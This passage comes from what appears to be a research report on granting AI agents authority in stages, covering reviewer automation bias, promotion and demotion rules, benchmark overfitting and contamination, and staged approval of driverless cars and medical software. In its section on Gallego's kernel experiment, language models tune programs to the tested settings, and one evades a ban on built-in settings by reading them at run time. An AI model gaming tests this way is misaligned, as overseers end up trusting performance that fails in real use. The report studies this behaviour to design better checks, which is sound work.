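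Automation bias also depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Claims handlers are experts in their work, so the higher figures may overstate their risk of automation bias.

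Most of these experiments tested whether people follow wrong advice. With an escalate-only agent, the greater risk is that handlers overlook a problem in a claim the agent did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring have found that people miss problems in this way when they use older automated systems. The report adds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

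#### Alarm fatigue and approval by habit

People who receive many false alarms start to dismiss the real ones. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, although many of those overrides were justified. An investigator who dismissed all of the agent's 67 flags without reading them would be right 73% of the time. Accurate flags can still make people more effective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending selected cases to a person raised the detection rate for misbehaving agents by about 15% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 1%.

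In approval mode the danger is inattention, because nearly everything the handler sees is correct. A handler who has approved 98 good payments in a row has little reason to study the next one. Inattention also makes the agent look better than it is, because the share of outputs that handlers correct is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they notice. If the agent is wrong on 10% of claims and handlers notice a quarter of those errors, they correct only 2.5% of claims.

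Giving someone the title of reviewer does not solve this. A 2022 analysis by Green, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites, compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people were generally unable to do what the policies asked.

### Do the remedies work?

A handler can **judge first**, recording a decision before seeing the agent's note. In *Stuck on Suggestions* and *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants gave their own answer first, and some still abandoned correct ones, so judging first does not remove the bias. The switching rates do not show how much it helps, because they include no comparison with people who saw the advice immediately. Better evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Steps that made people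 think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, while explanations of the advice did not.

The insurer could require a first judgment on a random tenth of claims. This would limit the extra time needed and give the insurer a set of human decisions that the agent had not influenced.

**Planted cases.** Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recommend occasionally testing reviewers with cases whose answers are known, but they do not measure the effect. Even a small test can separate good reviewers from poor ones. If the insurer plants 20 bad claims and expects a handler to catch at least 15, a handler who normally catches 90% will pass about 99% of the time, and one who catches half will pass only about 2% of the time. Some of the planted claims should be unflagged, and the payment system must recognise them all so that it doesn't pay them. AWS also plants cases in live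 traffic, but uses them to test the agent.

**Limits on workload.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. More time might therefore make mistakes less serious but not less frequent, though the evidence for this is descriptive and comes from a small number of cases.

The investigator's limited time is also a reason for a limit. One investigator can handle 40 flags in an eight-hour day at 12 minutes each. With 67 arriving, 27 would be left over every day, and 270 would be waiting after two working weeks. The insurer can hire a second investigator, or send only the 40 most serious flags and return the others to the ordinary queue, marked as not investigated. If one person rushed through all 67, each flag would get about seven minutes.

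In five experiments, also cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people engaged more with a task when checking the AI was easier or the stakes were higher. So a flag that links to the suspicious line of the invoice is likely to get more attention than one that gives a risk score.

### Promotion for one type of task at a time

Like *ZeroGate*, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, and it adds that each class needs its own track record. In its example, hundreds of successful restarts of computer services are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys those services depend on.

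Weber and Taneja turn this into a set of rules. For each skill, their Digital Apprentice starts by observing people. It then produces drafts in isolation, later prepares outputs that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The first step up from observing needs only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion requires all of the following:

1. The correction rate, meaning the share of outputs that a person had to correct, is lower in the latest window of consecutive outputs than it was three windows earlier.
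2. The latest rate is at or below a fixed limit.
3. If the operator has a validated quality score, enough of the latest outputs reach an acceptable score.
4. A person authorises the promotion.

Suppose the insurer uses windows of 200 burst-pipe claims and a limit of 3%. If handlers correct 16, 12, 9 and 5 claims in four successive windows, the correction rate falls from 8% to 2.5%, and the agent meets the first two conditions.

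An agent with no corrections in any window can never meet the first condition, because its rate cannot fall below zero. Yet an agent whose true correction rate stays at 3% would show a lower rate than three windows earlier about 44% of the time by chance. The limit in the second condition is the main safeguard, but it depends on reviewers paying attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that a reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

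Approval rates have similar problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that no measurement supports one practitioner's suggestion to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its actions without changes. It recommends counting rejected and expired proposals as well as completed ones, and checking what happened after each approval. If approvals and reversals are both rising, reviewers are probably approving too easily.

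#### Faster down than up

An agent whose score hovers around a threshold could gain and lose permissions every day. AWS prevents this with hysteresis, a higher threshold for promotion than for demotion. Its third level starts at 71 points out of 100, and an agent loses the level at that score. To enter the level, an agent needs 76 points and must stay above that mark for a full window of 50 actions. The system immediately demotes an agent if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or if the system detects an attempt to hijack it.

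Demotion should be faster than promotion because demoting a faulty agent a week late means a week of wrong payments, while the same delay in promoting a good one loses a week of savings. The 50-action window is still short for a promotion decision, since 50 actions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

Sudden demotion can also create a staffing problem. If the agent has been paying 400 claims a day and loses that permission overnight, handlers face about 67 extra hours of work a day at ten minutes a claim. The insurer needs staff who have time for this work and still know how to do it. Demoting the agent for one type of claim at a time reduces the extra load.

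#### Expiry and retesting

A promotion should expire when the gate results behind it expire. AWS retests an agent after every change to its prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the new version if it makes even one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test. In *Soei*, an agent is demoted automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes it hand back more unchecked work.

Shajari's continuous authorization can also demote an agent when only its surroundings change. Only evidence that is both valid and applicable to present conditions can support the agent's authority. After a flood, the insurer's exam result would still be valid but might not apply to flood claims, so the agent would lose its authority over those claims and keep it for broken windows. The same rule applies to agents that learn while they work, so their earlier authority does not automatically survive a change in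 what they have learned.

### Which of these designs have been measured

Most of these rules are proposals. AWS gives weights and thresholds as a template and reports no outcomes. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organised an expert's material into guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and returned to 0.957 when the system changed its method. The pilot involved no promotions or demotions, so it provides no evidence about the promotion rules.

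*Soei* reports measurements of the problem but not of its proposed solution. In 45 working sessions by one developer, an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the tasks the agent marked complete after editing, 42% had such a check. *Soei* proposes a target of 95% for an agent that works without step-by-step approval.

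*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) is the only report here of promotion and demotion in live operation. It describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in a major cloud provider's network. They begin by advising engineers, then act with prior approval, then act alone with review afterwards, and finally act alone on approved types of fault. To be promoted, an agent must keep meeting set thresholds for success, speed, needless actions, reversals and human overrides. Too many failures on one type of fault demote it for that type, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice.

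Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking division, reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes rather than the hours engineers took. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers.

These are encouraging results from a demanding setting, but Malik gives no number of incidents and no values for the thresholds. Without the number of incidents, readers cannot judge how strong the evidence from the clean record is. No harm in 100 needless repairs would be compatible with a true harm rate of 3%, and no harm in 10,000 with a rate of 0.03%. The 90% figure also covers the types of fault that the system handles best. The deployment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether gradual promotion made the agents safer than fixed permissions would have.

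### What success at referring shows about acting

The claims agent's record in escalate-only mode supports some promotions much better than others. If the insurer let the agent refuse every claim it flags, it would refuse 67 claims a day, 49 of them wrongly. If the agent could instead pay every claim it does not flag, 2 payments in 933 (about 0.2%) would go to claims that needed investigation, well below the 2% limit from Chow's rule.

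Even the second figure is not an error rate for payments. A good referral record shows that the agent can tell which claims need attention. To pay a claim, it must also calculate the right sum and send it only once to the right account, which it has never had to do while referring. The number of missed claims could also rise above 2 after promotion, since fraudsters who learn that unflagged claims are paid automatically have a reason to find out what the agent overlooks.

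The insurer can collect the missing evidence in approval mode by having a handler work out the amount for each claim in a random sample without seeing the agent's answer. It can then allow limited automatic payment, with a daily cap and audits of claims already paid.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that when failures are rare and severe, an operator may never see enough cases to justify letting an agent act on its own, even if every result so far has been good. If the insurer handles only a few dozen requests for urgent surgery a year, a person should keep making those decisions.

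## Controlled experiments: do systems learn the exam instead of the task?

The bounds for adaptive reuse describe the worst case for the insurer's exam. Researchers measure what usually happens by scoring a system twice, once on the cases its builders tuned it on and once on fresh cases of the same kind. A lower score on the fresh cases may mean that the system has learned the exam instead of the task, or that the fresh cases are harder. Much of the dispute over reuse is about how to tell these causes apart.

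### Separating tuning from harder cases

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts. Let S be the score on the old exam and T the score on the fresh one. Let A be the system's true accuracy on the population behind the old exam, and B its true accuracy on the population behind the fresh one. Then

S − T = (S − A) + (A − B) + (B − T).

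The first part contains the effect of tuning, the second is the effect of harder cases, and the third is random variation from drawing the fresh cases. Nobody can observe A or B directly, so one system's scores are not enough to separate the parts. Researchers therefore compare many systems, or check by other means that the fresh cases are equally hard.

The insurer could use an older agent as a control. Suppose the tuned agent scores 97% on the used exam and 91% on fresh claims, while an older agent that nobody tuned on either set scores 88% and 84%. The older agent's 4-point drop suggests that the fresh claims are harder. That leaves about 2 points of the tuned agent's 6-point drop that could come from tuning, but with 500 claims in each set, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

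### The rebuilt image tests

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions closely. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best classifier fell from 83% to 72%. The margin of error was about 1 point.

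The order of the classifiers barely changed, however. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If later classifiers had owed their higher scores to tuning, those gains would have been smaller than one point.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. To test this, they built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, varying the average share of paid online workers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label. Classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when average agreement was 93%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 11.8 points lower when it was 73%.

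A small change in how people select images can therefore move scores by 14 points. This does not prove that harder images caused the original drop, because the set with the largest drop was also the closest match to the old test, where agreement averaged 71%. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every classifier's old score by roughly the same amount. This would leave the ranking unchanged, but it could still put the insurer's agent above a fixed pass mark.

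A 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). The study compared the public rankings, which entrants could see and react to, with final rankings on separate data.

### New school mathematics problems

Language models brought a different problem, because a public exam may be in their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8k. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept the set private.

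Several checks suggest that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8k. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models trained before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets. Harder problems are therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in a model's score on GSM1k.

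Several families of models, particularly Phi and Mistral, scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k at almost every model size. Cruz and Aji cite a maximum drop of 13%, while the November 2024 version of the GSM1k paper gives 8%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. The strongest models showed little or no drop. The models that dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of GSM1k.

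Later work makes the maths results look less like an exception. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) argues that hidden test sets largely worked before the era of language models, and contrasts the image retests with the results for school mathematics. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers deliberately put exam questions into the training data of small models. With just one copy of the exam in their training data, models beat the estimated limit for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in deployed models.

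*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the publicly released model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 80% of the GSM8k test questions and their answers without any of them in its input. On 20 benchmarks, it had the highest average of four models, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of those questions even if it had never seen them before.

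In the same paper, two coding agents attempted 89 familiar programming tasks and altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the familiar tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k but harder to interpret, because the altered tasks may differ in difficulty from the originals.

### Programs tuned to their test settings

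*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports failures that arose while models improved programs against a test, so memorised answers cannot explain them. Gallego asked three frontier language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography.

Each search began with a working program and lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and software measured its speed and correctness under three settings, such as three input sizes. The new version replaced the current one only if it scored higher, and the model saw detailed results before the next round. Gallego withheld a fourth setting and tested only the final program on it.

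Of the 65 completed searches, 53 were wins, meaning that the final program was at least 5% faster than the original under the settings used in the search. Under the withheld setting, 16 of those 53 programs (30%) were less than 5% faster or gave wrong answers. With only 53 wins, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test, and they were instructed to produce programs that worked under any setting.

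The programs received the test settings as inputs, so they could treat those settings differently from others. In one cryptographic task, the search used only polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 added a fast routine for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case". The final program was 8.1 times as fast as the original at degree 2, but 10% slower than the original under the withheld setting, which used degree 3 and a different number system.

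Gallego graded each failure by its cause. The speeds in the table are multiples of the original program's speed.

| Grade | Number | What the program did | Example: speed in the search | Example: speed under the withheld setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Ran fast under the tested settings and correctly but slowly under others | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | Contained an error in a part that the search never ran | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
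| D | 3 | Relied on a statistical pattern in the test data | 6.9 | 1.02 |
| Benign | 2 | Improved, but had no room to show it under the withheld setting | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| C | 4, which passed | Had a special routine for a withheld setting that the instructions disclosed | 10.4 | 15.7 |

In the grade D example, the program relied on its work being spread evenly, and it lost its advantage when more than a third of the work fell in one place. In one benign case, a simulation of sound waves, the original and new programs both already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit under the withheld setting. Excluding the benign cases, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed for reasons connected with the search.

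Not all these failures are visible in the code. One grade A program had no special rule for the tested settings. It used a rewritten routine three times per unit of work in the search. Under the withheld setting, it used the routine 15 times per unit, ran out of fast memory and fell to a third of the original speed. All nine grade A programs still gave correct answers, so a gate that checked only correctness would have passed them.

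The grades involve some judgement. A language model assigned them, software checked the evidence it cited, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second language model regraded 21 programs without seeing the first grades. It gave 15 of them the same grade, and for 18 it reached the same conclusion about whether the program had exploited the test.

The experiment used one type of chip and one search for each combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches. The program for the polynomial task was again about 11% slower under the withheld setting, but because of a different shortcut. On another task, the model did not find a faster program. This kind of failure therefore seems more repeatable than any particular case of it.

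### Withheld conditions must be hard to guess

The four grade C programs do not count among the 16 failures because they passed the final test. The instructions for three tasks had mistakenly disclosed the withheld setting. Gallego reran those tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without it. With the disclosure, four of the nine final programs had a special routine for the withheld setting. All four routines disappeared without it, which is good evidence that the disclosure had caused them.

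The effect on passing was much less clear. Seven of the nine programs passed with the disclosure and eight without it. When Gallego removed the disclosure in one task, GPT-5.5's program fell from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.68 times, while the other two models' programs went from failing to passing. With only one search per combination, chance could explain changes in both directions.

A model may still guess a test setting that is kept secret. In another task, GPT-5.5 wrote a routine for the withheld setting because it was a standard size in a published cryptographic scheme. The model tuned routines for several possible sizes, so the program worked well, and Gallego did not treat this as gaming. But a test with such a predictable setting partly measures whether the model knows the standards. Withheld conditions should therefore be hard to guess as well as secret. In two other tasks,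 input sizes of 192 and 1,536 revealed that models had tuned their programs for powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024.

Forbidding shortcuts did not work well either. The rules for the polynomial task barred programs from having the setting built in. The winning program complied by reading the setting when it ran and choosing a routine to match.

For the insurer, withholding all hail claims from the development set would be a weak test, because anyone who has read its policies could write a rule for hail. Withholding an unusual combination would be a better test, such as two partial invoices for a loss on the day the policy terms changed. The insurer should also make test claims look like real ones. If every test claim had a number beginning with 9, the agent could behave differently on those claims, whether or not anyone intended it to.

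Gallego proves that hard-to-guess settings limit programs that recognise particular settings by name, but the proof does not cover grade D, where a program relies on a general pattern in the data. The insurer can look for that failure by changing the mix of claims, for example by testing the agent on a day when half the claims come from one storm.

### Experiments in which reuse did little harm

Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI agents that do machine-learning research overfit the data they use to compare their models. They gave agents based on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. An agent called the explorer trained models, received a score for each on a validation set and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. It could not see the validation examples. The researchers checked the results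 on a separate set, and the scores on the two sets stayed close on all eight tasks.

To find out why, they had another agent summarise the explorer's method in at most 32 tokens (short words or pieces of words), then gave a fresh agent only this summary and the training data. A summary that short has little room for details of thousands of validation cases, so a method that still works is probably good in general. At 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record, the fresh agent came close enough to the explorer's result or beat it. Without the summary, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

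A result counted as "close enough" if it was within 5% of the explorer's. For an explorer with 95% accuracy, 90.25% would qualify, despite almost twice as many errors. The comparison therefore broadly supports the explanation, but it could miss differences that would matter to the insurer.

In a second experiment, the explorer was told only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, it did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on the further set by at most 1.9 points.

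Bertran and colleagues also checked that their method could detect overfitting. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to do whatever it took to maximise the score. For several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on the further set. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. The insurer could try a similar check by asking a second team to rebuild the agent from a short description and the development set. If the new agent scored much worse on the exam, the insurer should investigate the original, though the original might also have scored better because of useful details that the description left out.

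In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured what happens when researchers use the test set to choose hyperparameters instead of holding it back until the end. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as how strongly a model adjusts after each error.

In each run, Fregonara and colleagues trained 30 versions of a model with random hyperparameters. They picked the best version on the validation set and the best on the test set, and compared the test scores of the two. They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The table gives the results for three of the benchmarks.

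| Benchmark | Task | Average inflation, by model design | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying images | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | Classifying simple signals | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC | Recognising sentences with the same meaning | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |

When there was no inflation, both methods had nearly always picked the same version. On three of the five benchmarks the model designs kept the same ranking, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places. The average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of the 24 combinations in the table. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is often fairly harmless when everybody does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly.

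That conclusion is reasonable for a leaderboard, but 1 point of inflation would lift the insurer's agent from 95.5% to the required 96.5%. Choosing on the test set can only raise a score, unlike variation between runs, which can also lower it. The experiment measured only selection from random versions, so it provides little evidence about adaptive reuse.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so the following explanations are plausible but untested.

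| Experiment | Feedback to the model or builder | Search | Test | Could the system recognise the test condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Speed and correctness for each setting | 10 to 15 rewrites | 3 settings | Yes |
| Bertran and colleagues, normal use | One score, or whether it improved | Up to several hundred rounds | 5,000 to 50,000 examples for most tasks | No access to the examples |
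| Bertran and colleagues, forced overfitting | The test examples themselves | Instructions to maximise the score | Smaller or mislabelled for several tasks | Yes |
| Fregonara and colleagues | Test accuracy | Best of 30 random versions | Random splits of 2,767 to 60,000 examples | No |

The freedom to treat test cases separately probably matters more than the number of attempts, which cannot be the main explanation because Gallego's searches were the shortest. A program can contain a separate routine for each test setting, whereas a hyperparameter affects how a model handles every image, so it is hard to choose one that helps only with the test images. Classifiers in the same field also tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues argued in 2019, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them on the test set.

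A test that gives more detailed feedback must be larger to guarantee its results. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing the result of a ten-round search to within a tenth of the scoring range would take about 530 settings if the model learned only whether each version had won, and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback in his experiment. His searches used three settings. Bertran and colleagues used far larger validation sets and saw little overfitting, even when the explorer received full scores.

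Unlike the image retests, Gallego's test used a withheld setting chosen to differ from those in the search. A program with a fast routine for degree 2 would do equally well on fresh data of degree 2, so a new sample of the same kind would not have exposed it. The insurer needs both a fresh random sample, to detect an inflated score, and withheld conditions, to test whether the agent can handle claims its builders did not prepare it for.

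The claims agent could resemble either group of experiments. Its prompt can hold separate rules for particular garages, invoice formats or types of loss, much as a program can hold separate routines. But the builders would see only a pass or a fail on a much larger exam, which would give them little to base such rules on, so the milder results are a better guide.

### Exam results and authority in live work

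The systems in these experiments had no authority, and their programs and classifications had no effect outside the test, so the number of failures doesn't measure how much harm they would do in real use. The 16 failures in Gallego's experiment include a program that was 1% faster instead of 5% and one that gave wrong answers.

The experiments also did not compare operators who granted authority based on a frozen exam with operators who used another rule. An exam could predict performance on fresh claims very well and still prevent little harm if handlers and payment limits already caught most errors, or if managers promoted the agent regardless of its result. To measure the benefit, researchers would need records of how much authority each system had, how often it made mistakes with that authority, and what those mistakes cost.

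## Records of staged authority in driving and medicine

Regulators of driverless cars and medical software keep some of the records needed for that comparison, though nobody has made it. They widen a machine's authority in steps, publish at least some of the conditions for each step, and then observe the results on public roads or in patients.

### California's permit ladder

California lets a company test its cars with a safety driver on board, then without one, and finally run a commercial service. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that, under rules the department adopted in 2026, a light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, and a heavy truck 500,000. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software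 and operations are safe. A law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), adds that 200,000 of a truck's combined million test miles must be in California. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the old rules barred vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from all three stages.

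The mileage alone is weak evidence of a low crash rate. US police record roughly one crash for every half a million miles, so a car that crashed five times as often as the average would still have about a 60% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. The mileage rule is therefore a minimum for entry, and most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case, which the company writes itself.

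Manufacturers must have their permits modified after certain changes, much as a change to the claims agent makes it a new candidate. According to Covington, the DMV can revoke a permit if testing or deployment poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Demotion therefore depends on the DMV's judgement, even though promotion has a numerical minimum.

### How Cruise lost its permits

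Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reached the final stage of an earlier version of this process. On 10 August 2023 a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public deployment. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension moved it down two stages.

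Part of the 22-day delay came from missing information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video to officials, had connection problems, and did not mention the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report in a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator that relies on a company's own account of a failure cannot demote the company for it until the company reports it truthfully. The insurer can avoid this problem simply by counting wrong payments from the payment system's records instead of the builders' reports.

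More test miles might not have helped, since Cruise had already announced a million driverless miles by February 2023, 20 times what the rules now require at that stage. The dangerous case was a person trapped under the car, and an examiner would have had to think of it and test it in simulation.

### What later crash data say about the ladder

Waymo also obtained California's permits in stages. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars in four cities with estimated rates for human drivers there. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes in which somebody was probably killed or seriously injured, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Because serious crashes are rare, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide,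 from 39% to 99%.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do on similar roads, though it calls for the usual caution because Waymo studied its own cars. It is weak evidence about the effect of the staged permits, because Cruise obtained the same kinds of permits and lost them, and two companies with opposite outcomes cannot show what the permits contributed.

Much of Waymo's driving was also in Phoenix, and Arizona requires no comparable sequence of permits. If Waymo did equally well in both states, California's permits alone could hardly explain its record. But Waymo uses similar software and internal checks everywhere, so practices it adopted to meet California's requirements may also protect passengers in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's crash rates in the two states therefore cannot show whether the permits made its driving safer.

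### Triage software that cannot remove a scan

Radiologists read scans from a queue, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage may wait behind dozens of people with nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for software that moves urgent scans forward. The first product in the category was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist.

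The FDA's regulation allows the software to prioritise scans and notify clinicians, but not to point to a location in the original image or remove a scan from the queue. The normal standard of care remains the default for every patient, so if ContaCT misses a blocked artery, a radiologist still reads the scan in its ordinary turn. This is the closest established case of escalate-only operation, and the FDA asked for fairly modest evidence before allowing it. Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans against the judgement of two neuroradiologists. ContaCT found about 88% of the blockages and correctly raised no alert on about 90% of the scans without one.

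The time such software saves depends on the hospital. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani et al., 2018) reports a three-month trial of an algorithm on 347 head scans that doctors had ordered as routine. The algorithm moved 94 of them forward, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans it moved forward, compared with 512 for routine scans. A specialist who reviewed the 34 apparent false alarms found that four probably did show bleeding that the first radiologist had missed.

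At a different hospital, the software made no measurable difference. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage et al., 2024) compared a period without triage software to a later one with it, covering almost 10,000 scans. Reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 147 minutes without the software and 150 with it, and radiologists were right more than 99% of the time in both periods. The software can improve little where radiologists already read urgent scans promptly and accurately.

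The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial in four Houston-area stroke centres. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, switched the software on at the hospitals in a random order and followed 243 patients whose clots doctors removed through a catheter. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the software's alerts. The trial did not test what would happen if the software could also take scans out of the queue.

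Moving some scans forward pushes others back. Baltruschat and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. With prioritisation, the average wait for a collapsed lung fell from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,293, because newly flagged cases kept moving ahead of one the software had missed. A maximum waiting time, like the one for the insurer's referral queue, greatly reduced the problem.

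False alarms are common even when a program is fairly accurate. In a US teleradiology service where about 2.7% of head scans showed bleeding, Del Gaizo and colleagues (2024) found that a detection program caught 76% of the bleeds and correctly left 92% of the other scans unflagged. Only 21% of its flags were correct, somewhat worse than the claims agent's 27%.

### Software that decides without a clinician

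Two months after ContaCT, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. IDx-DR can therefore remove a patient from the queue, which triage software cannot do.

The FDA accepted a trial on live patients as evidence for an autonomous AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which recruited 900 patients at ten clinics. It was a frozen exam, with the software and pass marks fixed beforehand. An independent reading centre judged each patient's eyes from more detailed images than the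 software received.

| | ContaCT | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Alerts a specialist; every scan stays in the queue | Refers the patient or sends them away for a year |
| Test cases | 300 stored scans | 819 analysed patients, recruited for the trial |
| Share of disease found | About 88% | 87.2% |
| Share of healthy cases recognised | About 90% | 90.7% |
| A missed case | Waits for a radiologist | May wait a year for another test |

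The two products have almost the same accuracy, although they look for different diseases, but the one with more authority went through a better test. IDx-DR beat its pass marks of 85% and 82.5% less decisively than the headline result suggests, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of disease it found extends down to 81.8%. It missed 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease. It may still be worthwhile for people who would otherwise have had no eye test, but the trial compared the software with a reading centre, not with what happens to patients who go untested.

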